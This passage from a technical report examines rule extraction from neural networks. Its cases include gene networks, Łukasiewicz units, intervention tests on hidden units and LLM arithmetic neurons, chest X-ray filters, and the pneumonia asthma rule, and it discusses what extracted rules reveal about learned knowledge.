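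The researchers tested the method on Boolean networks, models of genes that switch each other on and off. Each gene's next state depends on the current state of all the genes, so each data point pairs an interpretation I, the current states, with T_P(I), the next states. With 16% of the data, the method predicted over 97% of the states correctly. With 40%, it predicted every state correctly and found the true rules of every network tested.

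Rules for genes need negation because some genes suppress others. Baugh and colleagues extracted these rules for one gene of budding yeast, where the head refers to the next moment:

- g₂ ← g₁, g₂
- g₂ ← g₁, ¬g₈
- g₂ ← g₂, ¬g₈

Together, the rules for gene 2 mean "2 of {g₁, g₂, ¬g₈}". Gene 8 counts against gene 2, but genes 1 and 2 together outweigh it. The five rules for gene 7 are likewise the five ways to choose four literals from {¬g₄, ¬g₆, g₇, ¬g₈, g₁₀}. A DNF network has to list each of these combinations separately. The programs for this yeast score 0.993 on average, which is very good for single steps. But in a simulation of many steps, one wrong transition can lead to a different final state.

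### Discovered rules and true rules

In noughts and crosses, × wins with three in a row, which takes eight rules with three literals each. Neural Logic Networks found exactly these eight. In a preliminary test, another network also made no mistakes but had different rules for the diagonals. According to these, × has won if a diagonal contains no ○:

- × wins ← ×₁, ×₅, ×₉
- × wins ← ¬○₁, ¬○₅, ¬○₉

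The second rule would be wrong for an empty board, but the data contain only finished games. Every line that could win for ○ crosses both diagonals, so if a diagonal contains no ○, then ○ has not won. The game cannot be a draw either, because the board would be full and the diagonal without ○ would consist of three ×s. So × must have won. The two rules are not one-step equivalent over all interpretations, but the two programs give the same result for every finished game.

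The second Monks problem has 15 true rules. The networks found 18.6 rules on average, including 53% of the true ones, or eight. So more than half of the rules they found were not in the true program. (The paper's figure of 24% "excess" rules only compares the total of 18.6 with 15.)

The researchers also compared their networks with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which learns similar rules but adds them up with weights in its last layer:

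| Data | Neural Logic Networks: F1 | Rules | RRL: F1 | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 100% | 8 | 100% | 314 |
| Chess endgame | 99.3% | 9 | 99.5% | 462 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1% | 7 | 98.9% | 35 |
| Wine | 94.4% | 29 | 95.6% | 39 |
| Monks 2 | 79.2% | 19 | 95.3% | 101 |
| Census income | 65.4% | 69 | 80.3% | 2,855 |
| Balance scale | 57.5% | 94 | 73.9% | 692 |

On the first four datasets, requiring a plain program barely lowers the score and shortens the rule set, in two cases by a factor of more than 30. On the last three, it lowers the score by about 15 points. The census gap may be smaller than it looks. RRL also beats XGBoost there by ten points, which is surprising because XGBoost is a strong method that doesn't have to produce readable rules. The two F1 scores may use different averages over the classes.

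### Łukasiewicz networks

In the networks so far, rounding is what makes the units logical. Łukasiewicz logic allows truth values anywhere between 0 and 1, so some units with numerical activations already compute its connectives:

- not a = 1 − a
- a and b = max(0, a + b − 1)
- a or b = min(1, a + b)

These operations agree with ordinary logic for 0 and 1, but they can give surprising results for values in between. If two statements are each 0.5 true, their "and" is 0 and their "or" is 1. Ten statements that are each 0.9 true have an "and" of 0. Cingillioglu and Russo note that their units follow this logic when an input of 0 means "unknown". The rules h ← a and h ← b would then derive h for a patient about whom nothing is known.

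Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, uses units that cut off their sum at 0 and 1. A unit with p weights of 1, n weights of −1 and no others is exactly an "and" of its literals if its bias is 1 − p, and an "or" if its bias is n. For the literals a and ¬b, for example, a − b gives "and", and a − b + 1 gives "or". If every unit meets one of these conditions, their formulas combine into one that equals the network for all inputs between 0 and 1.

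A unit can have whole-number weights and still fail the condition. For example, a unit with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes "2 of {a, b, c}" on inputs of 0 and 1. Leandro splits such a unit into units with two inputs each and keeps the closest result. The candidates include "(a or b) and c", which is wrong when only a and b are on, and "(a and b) or c", which is wrong when only c is on. He rates closeness by λ = e^(−error), where the error is the average difference between the original unit's output and the candidate's. Each of these candidates is wrong on one of the eight 0/1 inputs, so λ is about 0.88. This scale is generous, because the error can't exceed 1 and so λ never falls below 0.37. Even a formula that is wrong on half of all 0/1 inputs gets 0.61.

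The rule "(a and b) or (c and (a or b))" is exact on these inputs, so the approximation is a limitation of this splitting method. When the inputs and outputs are either on or off, full exploration leaves no gap between the rules and the network, although Leandro writes that extraction after training leaves an "irreducible" one.

Training also has to bring the weights to whole numbers. Leandro tests three methods. The Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm doesn't always reach them. The other two always do, one by computing with rounded weights during training and the other by penalizing values between whole numbers. Levenberg–Marquardt recovered "x₁ and (not x₃ or x₆)" from its truth table in one of ten attempts, and a second formula in five. Leandro also adds skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The unit that adds them has two weights of 1, so a bias of −1 makes it an "and"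 and a bias of 0 makes it an "or". This holds at any depth, but it doesn't make the units inside the layer readable.

On six standard data sets, the best method's average accuracy was between 60% and 71%. For the second Monks problem it was 70.4%, and always answering "no" would score 67.1%. Only one network in these experiments gave an exact formula without any rewriting. It was for the third Monks problem and had an accuracy of 97.2%:

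class = not (body shape or jacket colour)

The formula doesn't name the values, but the published definition of the problem suggests what they are. In the notation of this report, that definition is:

- class ← ¬octagonal body, ¬blue jacket
- class ← green jacket, sword

If the formula refers to "octagonal" and "blue", it is the first of these rules. The missing second rule fully explains the remaining 2.8%, because 12 of the 432 cases (2.8%) have an octagonal body, a green jacket and a sword. The formula therefore describes the network exactly but leaves out part of the problem. Leandro instead attributes the remainder to noise in the data.

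Leandro also presents a formula for heart disease with an accuracy of 85%, from the method that penalizes values in between. But his results table lists the same accuracy of 60% for all ten networks trained this way, and he writes that they had come to give the same answer for every input, so the formula can't come from any of those ten.

### What the atoms stand for

In the image tests of Cingillioglu and Russo, the atoms come from earlier layers that the rules don't describe. Their rule for "between" has eight literals, four of them negated, and is right for 97% of the test images. Its literals refer to numbered relations between objects. Removing relation 6 lowered accuracy by 18%, more than removing any other, but the researchers couldn't link that relation to shape, colour or position. Baugh and colleagues' rules for forest cover have the same weakness, because a separate network produces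 the atoms.

For other numerical data, Baugh and colleagues learn cut-offs, which are easier to read but not always meaningful. One of their breast cancer programs contains the conditions "feature 0 is above −269.8" and "feature 3 is above −13.1". The features are quantities such as age, body-mass index and blood levels, which can't be negative. Unless the researchers rescaled them, both conditions hold for every patient and add nothing to the rules.

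Some tasks don't suit such atoms. A balance scale tips to the side where weight times distance is larger, which is a single comparison of two products. A Neural Logic Network can't multiply its inputs, so it would have to list all 625 combinations to get every case right.

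## What extracted rules show about learned knowledge

People who extract rules often describe them as the network's knowledge. Kodavanti and colleagues, for example, call networks "portable knowledge repositories" that others can turn into readable models. The reasoning behind such descriptions goes roughly like this:

1. The extracted rules give the same answers as the network.
2. A network's answers show what it knows.
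3. So the rules state what the network knows.

In a weak sense, a network "knows" that h follows from a and b if it switches on h whenever a and b are on. In this sense, saying that the network knows the extracted rules adds nothing to reporting their fidelity. People who want to explain a decision or reuse what a network has learned usually mean "knows" in a stronger sense, that the network switches on h because a and b are on.

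### Where rules and network disagree

If all inputs and outputs are on or off, an exact rule set exists and the first premise always holds. But most published rule sets are approximate, and a rule set with high average fidelity can still have a large gap. In the example, the rules had 99.9% fidelity but lacked the only condition that switches on h.

The rules and the network can disagree much more often on inputs unlike the training data. Kodavanti and colleagues defined heart disease patients outside the middle 95% of the data as extreme. The rules classified 85.7% of these patients correctly and the network 71.9%, so the two disagreed on at least 13.8% of them. On the breast cancer data, with the same cutoff, the network did better on extreme patients, classifying 98.7% correctly compared with 93.3% for the rules.

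Kodavanti and colleagues think rules do well on extreme patients because the rules capture general principles. If so, the network didn't apply those principles to these patients, so either only the rules contain them or the network's answers don't fully show what it has learned.

One could reply that the disagreements are slips, like the mistakes that someone who can add sometimes makes in a long sum, and that the rules might describe what the network has learned without them. This reply keeps the first premise but gives up the second, because someone must now decide which of the network's answers count as slips. It also doesn't help a reader who wants to find the network's mistakes.

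A better reply is to limit the claim. Rules tested on typical patients describe what the network does with typical patients, just as a law of physics may hold only within a certain range of temperatures. But a rule such as h ← a, b does not show which inputs it was tested on, so whoever publishes the rules has to add that information.

### Same answers, different workings

Even exact rules may fail to show why a network gives its answers. The two attention heads in the "Vancouver" and "Montreal" example always give the same output, but "Montreal" counts against that output in only one of them.

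A single network can also have several smallest rule sets that give different reasons for the same output, such as the two minimal programs for a function of the atoms p, q and r. When q and r are on and p is off, one program derives the output from q and the absence of p, and the other derives it from q and r. Both conditions are sufficient, so both programs are correct, but neither lists every reason. The list of all prime implicants does, though it still describes only the function the network computes.

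Looking inside the network doesn't necessarily give a unique answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a small network that had learned "exclusive or". The researchers tested every part of the network with all other units and connections removed, and found 85 parts that still computed the function perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these parts as a logic gate that fits the unit's activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per part, or 45,543 in total, most of which are incompatible with each other. They consider this an underestimate because they didn't include gates spread over several units.

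Someone who accepts the second premise can reply that two networks contain the same knowledge if they give the same output for every input. This is hard to dispute as long as nobody changes the networks. But people train networks further and reuse parts of them, and two networks that gave the same outputs before may then behave differently.

### Is "tree" the network's concept or the analyst's?

Extracted rules may also contain concepts that the network doesn't use. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, give an example like the earlier one about ripe fruit, but with oaks and maples. Their other two atoms have no meaning, so let them stand for "diseased" and "fell" (the tree should come down). The rules extracted from the network are:

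- fell ← oak, diseased
- fell ← maple, diseased

With the background rules tree ← oak and tree ← maple, the single rule fell ← tree, diseased can replace both.

Under Labaf's definition, such a replacement is correct if the new rules and the background knowledge together derive the same outputs as the old rules for every input. The rule about trees is correct in this sense. But suppose the background knowledge also contains tree ← birch. If the network has an input for birches and never recommends felling them, the rule about trees is now incorrect. If the network has no input for birches, the rule is still correct. A reader will probably apply it to birches too, but that generalization comes from the analyst, because the network has never processed a birch.

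Labaf also has to restrict the background knowledge so that it doesn't add conclusions that the network doesn't produce. In one of her examples, a network has two inputs, each of which switches on its own output. If the inputs are "oak" and "tree" and the outputs are "has acorns" and "has leaves", then turning on only "oak" switches on only "has acorns". But with the background rule tree ← oak, any rules that reproduce the network's output for "tree" will also derive "has leaves" for an oak. That conclusion is true, but it doesn't match the network's output, so no correct rule set exists in this case. Labaf therefore doesn't allow background rules to derive input atoms.

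Background knowledge also makes rules shorter only for readers who already have it. In another of Labaf's examples, it reduces eight rules with nine body literals to four rules with four. But the background knowledge itself consists of five rules with six literals, so someone who has to read everything now has nine rules with ten literals. (Labaf writes that this example has only one reduced solution. But the original eight rules are also a reduced solution, since her own proof shows that the original program always reproduces the network.)

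Sarker and colleagues tried the idea on photographs. They took three pictures of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor warehouses, together with lists of the objects in each, and linked the objects to a public hierarchy of about 25,000 concepts. A program then searched for descriptions that fit all the outdoor pictures and none of the indoor ones. It returned ten:

- The picture contains a window, a building, a road, a roadway, a transitway, a land transitway, a land area or a "self-connected object" (eight separate descriptions).
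- The picture contains no floor.
- The picture contains no ceiling.

All ten descriptions fit the six pictures perfectly, so nothing in the data favors one over another. "Self-connected object" is on the list because the hierarchy places roads under it. But the hierarchy defines the term as anything that doesn't consist of disconnected parts, which should also include the boxes and shelves in the indoor pictures. This description therefore seems to depend on how the hierarchy classifies its terms. In another test, the program had to combine "no furniture" with "no industrial supply" because the hierarchy doesn't count a shelf as furniture.

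The descriptions also can't show what a network has learned, because these tests didn't use one. The pictures came already classified, and Sarker and colleagues assumed for the demonstration that a trained network had assigned the classes. A real network might have separated the pictures by the brightness of the sky, which was not among the listed objects. In one test, the program described four pictures of mountains as pictures that contain a body of water, because all four happened to show a river or lake. Sarker and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and suggest that a person could use such descriptions to notice likely mistakes.

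### Changing the network's hidden units

We can test whether a network uses the concept "tree" by changing its hidden units. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) lists several kinds of intervention, including setting a unit to zero, replacing the computation of a group of units, and copying a unit's activation from one run of the network into another. Researchers call the last kind an interchange intervention when they use it to test a proposed description of the network.

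These two networks compute the same function, and either version of the felling rules describes both exactly:

| | Hidden units | Output "fell" is on when |
|---|---|---|
| First network | u₁: oak + diseased > 1.5; u₂: maple + diseased > 1.5 | u₁ + u₂ > 0.5 |
| Second network | t: oak + maple > 0.5; v: diseased > 0.5 | t + v > 1.5 |

Run each network with only "diseased" on, but copy hidden activations from a run with only "oak" on. If the network uses the concept "tree", there should be a part of the hidden layer where copying makes "tree" true while "diseased" stays true, and the output should come on. In the second network, copying t does this. In the first network, nothing in the hidden layer does, because u₁ and u₂ are both off for a healthy oak, just as they are when there is no tree at all. "Tree" is therefore a concept of the second network but not of the first. (The test has to concern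 hidden units. Copying the two inputs "oak" and "maple" would give the predicted result in both networks.)

If someone later wants diseased birches felled as well, the second network needs only a new connection from "birch" to t, while the first needs another hidden unit.

With large networks, researchers can't try every pair of runs and usually report a score. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of tested pairs for which the prediction is correct. Our networks have eight inputs, which make 64 pairs. Copying t in the second network gives the predicted output for all 64. In the first network, copying both hidden units gives the predicted output for 40 pairs, and copying one of them gives it for 44. Copying nothing gives it for 52, or 81%, because the output often already matches the prediction. A score of 81% here would therefore not be evidence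 of the concept.

Such a test also needs a proposed high-level model. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher supplies this model and then tests it, or trains the network to follow it. If "tree" passes the test, the concept describes the network's workings, even though the researcher thought of it first. Other proposed concepts may pass too.

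Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, combine rule extraction with interventions on language models that do arithmetic. Their units are single numbers in the output of a model's feedforward layers. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Give the model problems with two numbers below 300, and learn rules for when its answer is correct. The conditions are statements such as "the first number is divisible by 3", most of them suggested by another language model.
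2. Replace units with their average activation, first in groups and then singly, to find units that change at least a fifth of the answers in some group of problems.
3. For each of these units, learn a further rule that predicts which answers change.

The last two columns of this table show how many answers change when at least one of the units, replaced on its own, is enough to change them:

| Model | Correct answers | Units found | Units with an accurate rule | Correct answers that become wrong | Wrong answers that become correct |
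|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 | 100% | 72.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 | 100% | 48.6% |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 | 100% | 11.7% |

"Accurate" means a correlation of at least 0.7 between the rule's predictions and the actual changes on new problems. For Qwen2-7B, only 41 units reach 0.7 when Sovrano and colleagues fit and score the rules on all the problems. This is odd, since rules usually score higher on the data used to fit them.

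The figures of 100% are less surprising than they look, because each model has dozens of such units and each affects many answers. The rules are more informative. For many units in Qwen2-7B, a short rule about the numbers predicts which answers change, whereas one would expect damage to a single procedure for addition to affect all kinds of sums. This fits the earlier finding by Nikankin and colleagues, whom Sovrano and colleagues cite, that language models do arithmetic with many separate heuristics, such as units that respond when a number ends in 0 or when the result lies in a certain range.

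A rule extracted only from a model's correct answers, such as "the model gives the sum of the two numbers", would fit those answers but suggest a general method that the model may not have. Sovrano and colleagues' rules avoid this problem, but they describe when a unit matters, not what the model will answer. GPT-J-6B gets 98% of the problems wrong, so the rules extracted from it can hardly describe knowledge of arithmetic.

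The list of units is also incomplete. Compared with an exhaustive search on Qwen2-7B, the faster search found 120 of the 160 units that turn correct answers wrong, but only 11 of the 168 that turn wrong answers correct.

### Chest X-rays

In *From explanation to intervention*, Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) tried rule extraction on a medical task where an expert could judge the result. They trained a convolutional network to recognise pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, using 400 X-rays for training and 80 for validation. Half of the X-rays in each set showed an effusion and the rest were healthy. They then used ERIC, the competitor of NeSyFOLD mentioned earlier, to extract rules from the 512 filters (which the study calls kernels) in the last convolutional layer. No rule had more than three literals.

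The first rule set used five filters. An experienced medical professional found no meaningful connection between three of them and pleural effusion. Two of these three respond to the right collarbone, which is far from where the fluid normally collects, and the third has no clear meaning. Ngan and colleagues replaced them with two filters for the hilar regions, where blood vessels and airways enter the lungs. In a further version, they exchanged the filter for the outline of the heart for another with the same label. The results were:

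| | Effusions found | Healthy images recognised | Fidelity | Errors | Network's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 95.0% | 97.5% | – | 15 | – |
| First rules | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% | 22 | 15 |
| Edited rules | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 21 | 12 |
| One filter exchanged | 92.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 22 | 12 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the others if all the figures refer to the 400 training images. They seem to, because 93.0% of the 40 validation images with an effusion would be 37.2, which is not a whole number. The first rules disagree with the network on seven images and make seven more errors than it does. The network must therefore be right on all seven, and the rules must repeat all 15 of its mistakes. The M-of-N rules for DNA did much worse, agreeing with the network on only 10% to 31% of its errors. But both the network and the rules were fitted to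 these 400 images, so the figures are weak evidence about new patients.

The rules were useful in the expert's review because they showed where to look, though it took medical knowledge to notice that the collarbone has little to do with an effusion. The rules also helped to explain individual mistakes. They classified one healthy validation image as an effusion, and the rule that fired depended on the area around the point where the windpipe divides, which whiteness had made look unclear.

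The edited rules could mislead a reader, though. The network itself did not change and still has its collarbone filters. The edited rules make more medical sense but describe the network slightly less well, since the number of disagreements with it rose from seven to 12. They are more useful for making diagnoses, but they may give too favourable a picture of the network to someone deciding whether to trust it.

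Ngan and colleagues also changed the network itself by muting filters, which means setting their outputs to zero:

| Filters left active | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 96.2% |
| Those linked to one of nine anatomical regions (19%) | 94.3% |
| All the others (81%) | 93.0% |
| Those for the four regions in the edited rules | 92.0% |
| Those for the collarbones and the lower outer corners of the lungs | 54.8% |

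The filters for the four regions in the edited rules are therefore enough to achieve most of the network's accuracy, which supports the rules. But the filters without a clear anatomical meaning do nearly as well on their own, so the network has the information it needs in more than one place. Rules built only from filters that almost never match any region did poorly, finding 48.5% of the effusions and recognising 64.0% of the healthy images. Ngan and colleagues suggest that these filters may have learned nothing relevant, but they also conclude from the muting tests that the uninterpretable filters as a whole contain useful information. A rule set may also do poorly because a few on/off literals can't express what a group of filters encodes.

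The atoms in ERIC's rules are filters with labels such as QN and ET. To name the filters, Ngan and colleagues trained a second network to outline nine regions of the chest, then checked which region most often overlapped with each filter's response. The name indicates where a filter responds, but not what it responds to. They note that a filter for the collarbone might detect how the patient was positioned. They therefore also compared the filters' responses with standard measures of image texture and found, for example, that the responses of the two filters for the outline of the heart track the variation in brightness there.

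If we replaced every name in a rule set with a number, the rules would match the network just as well, so we need separate evidence for the names. This is usually simple for an input unit, because whoever prepared the data decided when the unit is on, for example when a record mentions asthma. For a hidden unit, we have to examine which inputs activate it and what happens when we change it.

### The asthma rule

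The best-known example of a dangerous rule in medical AI is often described as something a neural network learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, they gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived in 86% of pairs, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

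A separate program that learned rules directly from the data produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that sent them home because the rule classed them as low risk would have put them in danger.

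Nobody had extracted this rule from a neural network. Caruana and colleagues inferred that if the rule learner had found the pattern, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) uses the weaker phrase "pretty sure". The project team then decided against using the networks on patients, mainly because nobody could tell what other similar patterns the networks contained.

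The inference is plausible, because logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and so did a newer kind of model that Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients in one of the original data sets. But researchers could easily have checked the network directly, even without access to its weights, by switching the asthma input on and off in a number of patients' records and comparing the predictions.

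Rules learned from the same data can also omit patterns that the network has learned. The newer model predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too received faster or more intensive care. Caruana believes that the 1990s network had also learned the pattern for chest pain, and a similar one for heart disease. The rule learner had not found either, so nobody noticed them at the time, and someone who removed only the asthma rule might have thought the problem was solved.

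Rules extracted from the network itself would have been better evidence of what it had learned, but they would not have explained why patients with asthma did well. The network received no information about treatment, so the rule "low risk if asthma" would have described its answers correctly whether these patients were protected by asthma or by their doctors. As Caruana points out, the same prediction may be right for one purpose and wrong for another. An insurer can use this one to estimate how many patients will die under normal care, but a hospital can't use it to decide whom to admit.

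### What a negated literal tells us about a network

A negated literal could describe something the network computes, or it could result from how someone encoded the inputs. The definition of a prime implicant partly answers this. Suppose h ← a, ¬b is one. Without ¬b, the body no longer guarantees h, so there is an input with a on where h is off. In that input, b must be on, or the original rule would fire. Switching off b alone then switches h on. So for every negated literal in a prime implicant, there is at least one input where switching off that atom alone switches the output on.

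This dependence is a fact about the network's function, whatever we call the atoms, but it may have little practical importance if the input in question can't occur. Longer rules don't guarantee that the output depends on every input they mention. For example, full exploration of the two-atom network gives the rule q ← p, ¬q, although the output q doesn't depend on the input q.

Whether the literal appears with or without ¬ depends on the encoding. In the X-ray study, a filter counts as true if its total response to an image is above its average over the training images. One of the edited rules is:

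effusion ← ¬ET, ¬QT

ET responds to the middle of the upper chest and QT to the left hilar region. Both respond more strongly to clear images, in which the airways and blood vessels are visible, so ¬ET and ¬QT mean that these areas look hazy. The rule with two negations therefore describes visible signs of disease. QN, the filter for the outline of the heart, responds more strongly when there is an effusion, so ¬QN is a sign of health. If ERIC had defined the atoms ET and QT as "at or below average", the rule with two negations would contain none.

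As with NeSyFOLD, the cut-off depends on the training images. If fewer of them showed effusions, the same image could change from ¬QN to QN.

The meaning of the absence depends on how people recorded the data. In the pneumonia records, a value of 0 for a blood test or the heart rate usually meant that nobody had measured it or someone had assumed it was normal. The heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The newer model predicted a lower risk for patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tended not to order this test for patients who looked healthy.

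A rule extracted from such a model might be low risk ← ¬urea-measured. A missing result probably means that a doctor saw no reason to test the patient, though a closed-world reading might suggest that the patient's kidneys are fine. If the hospital began to test everyone, the rule would still match the model exactly but would never fire, and the data would no longer reflect the doctor's judgement that had made the rule useful.
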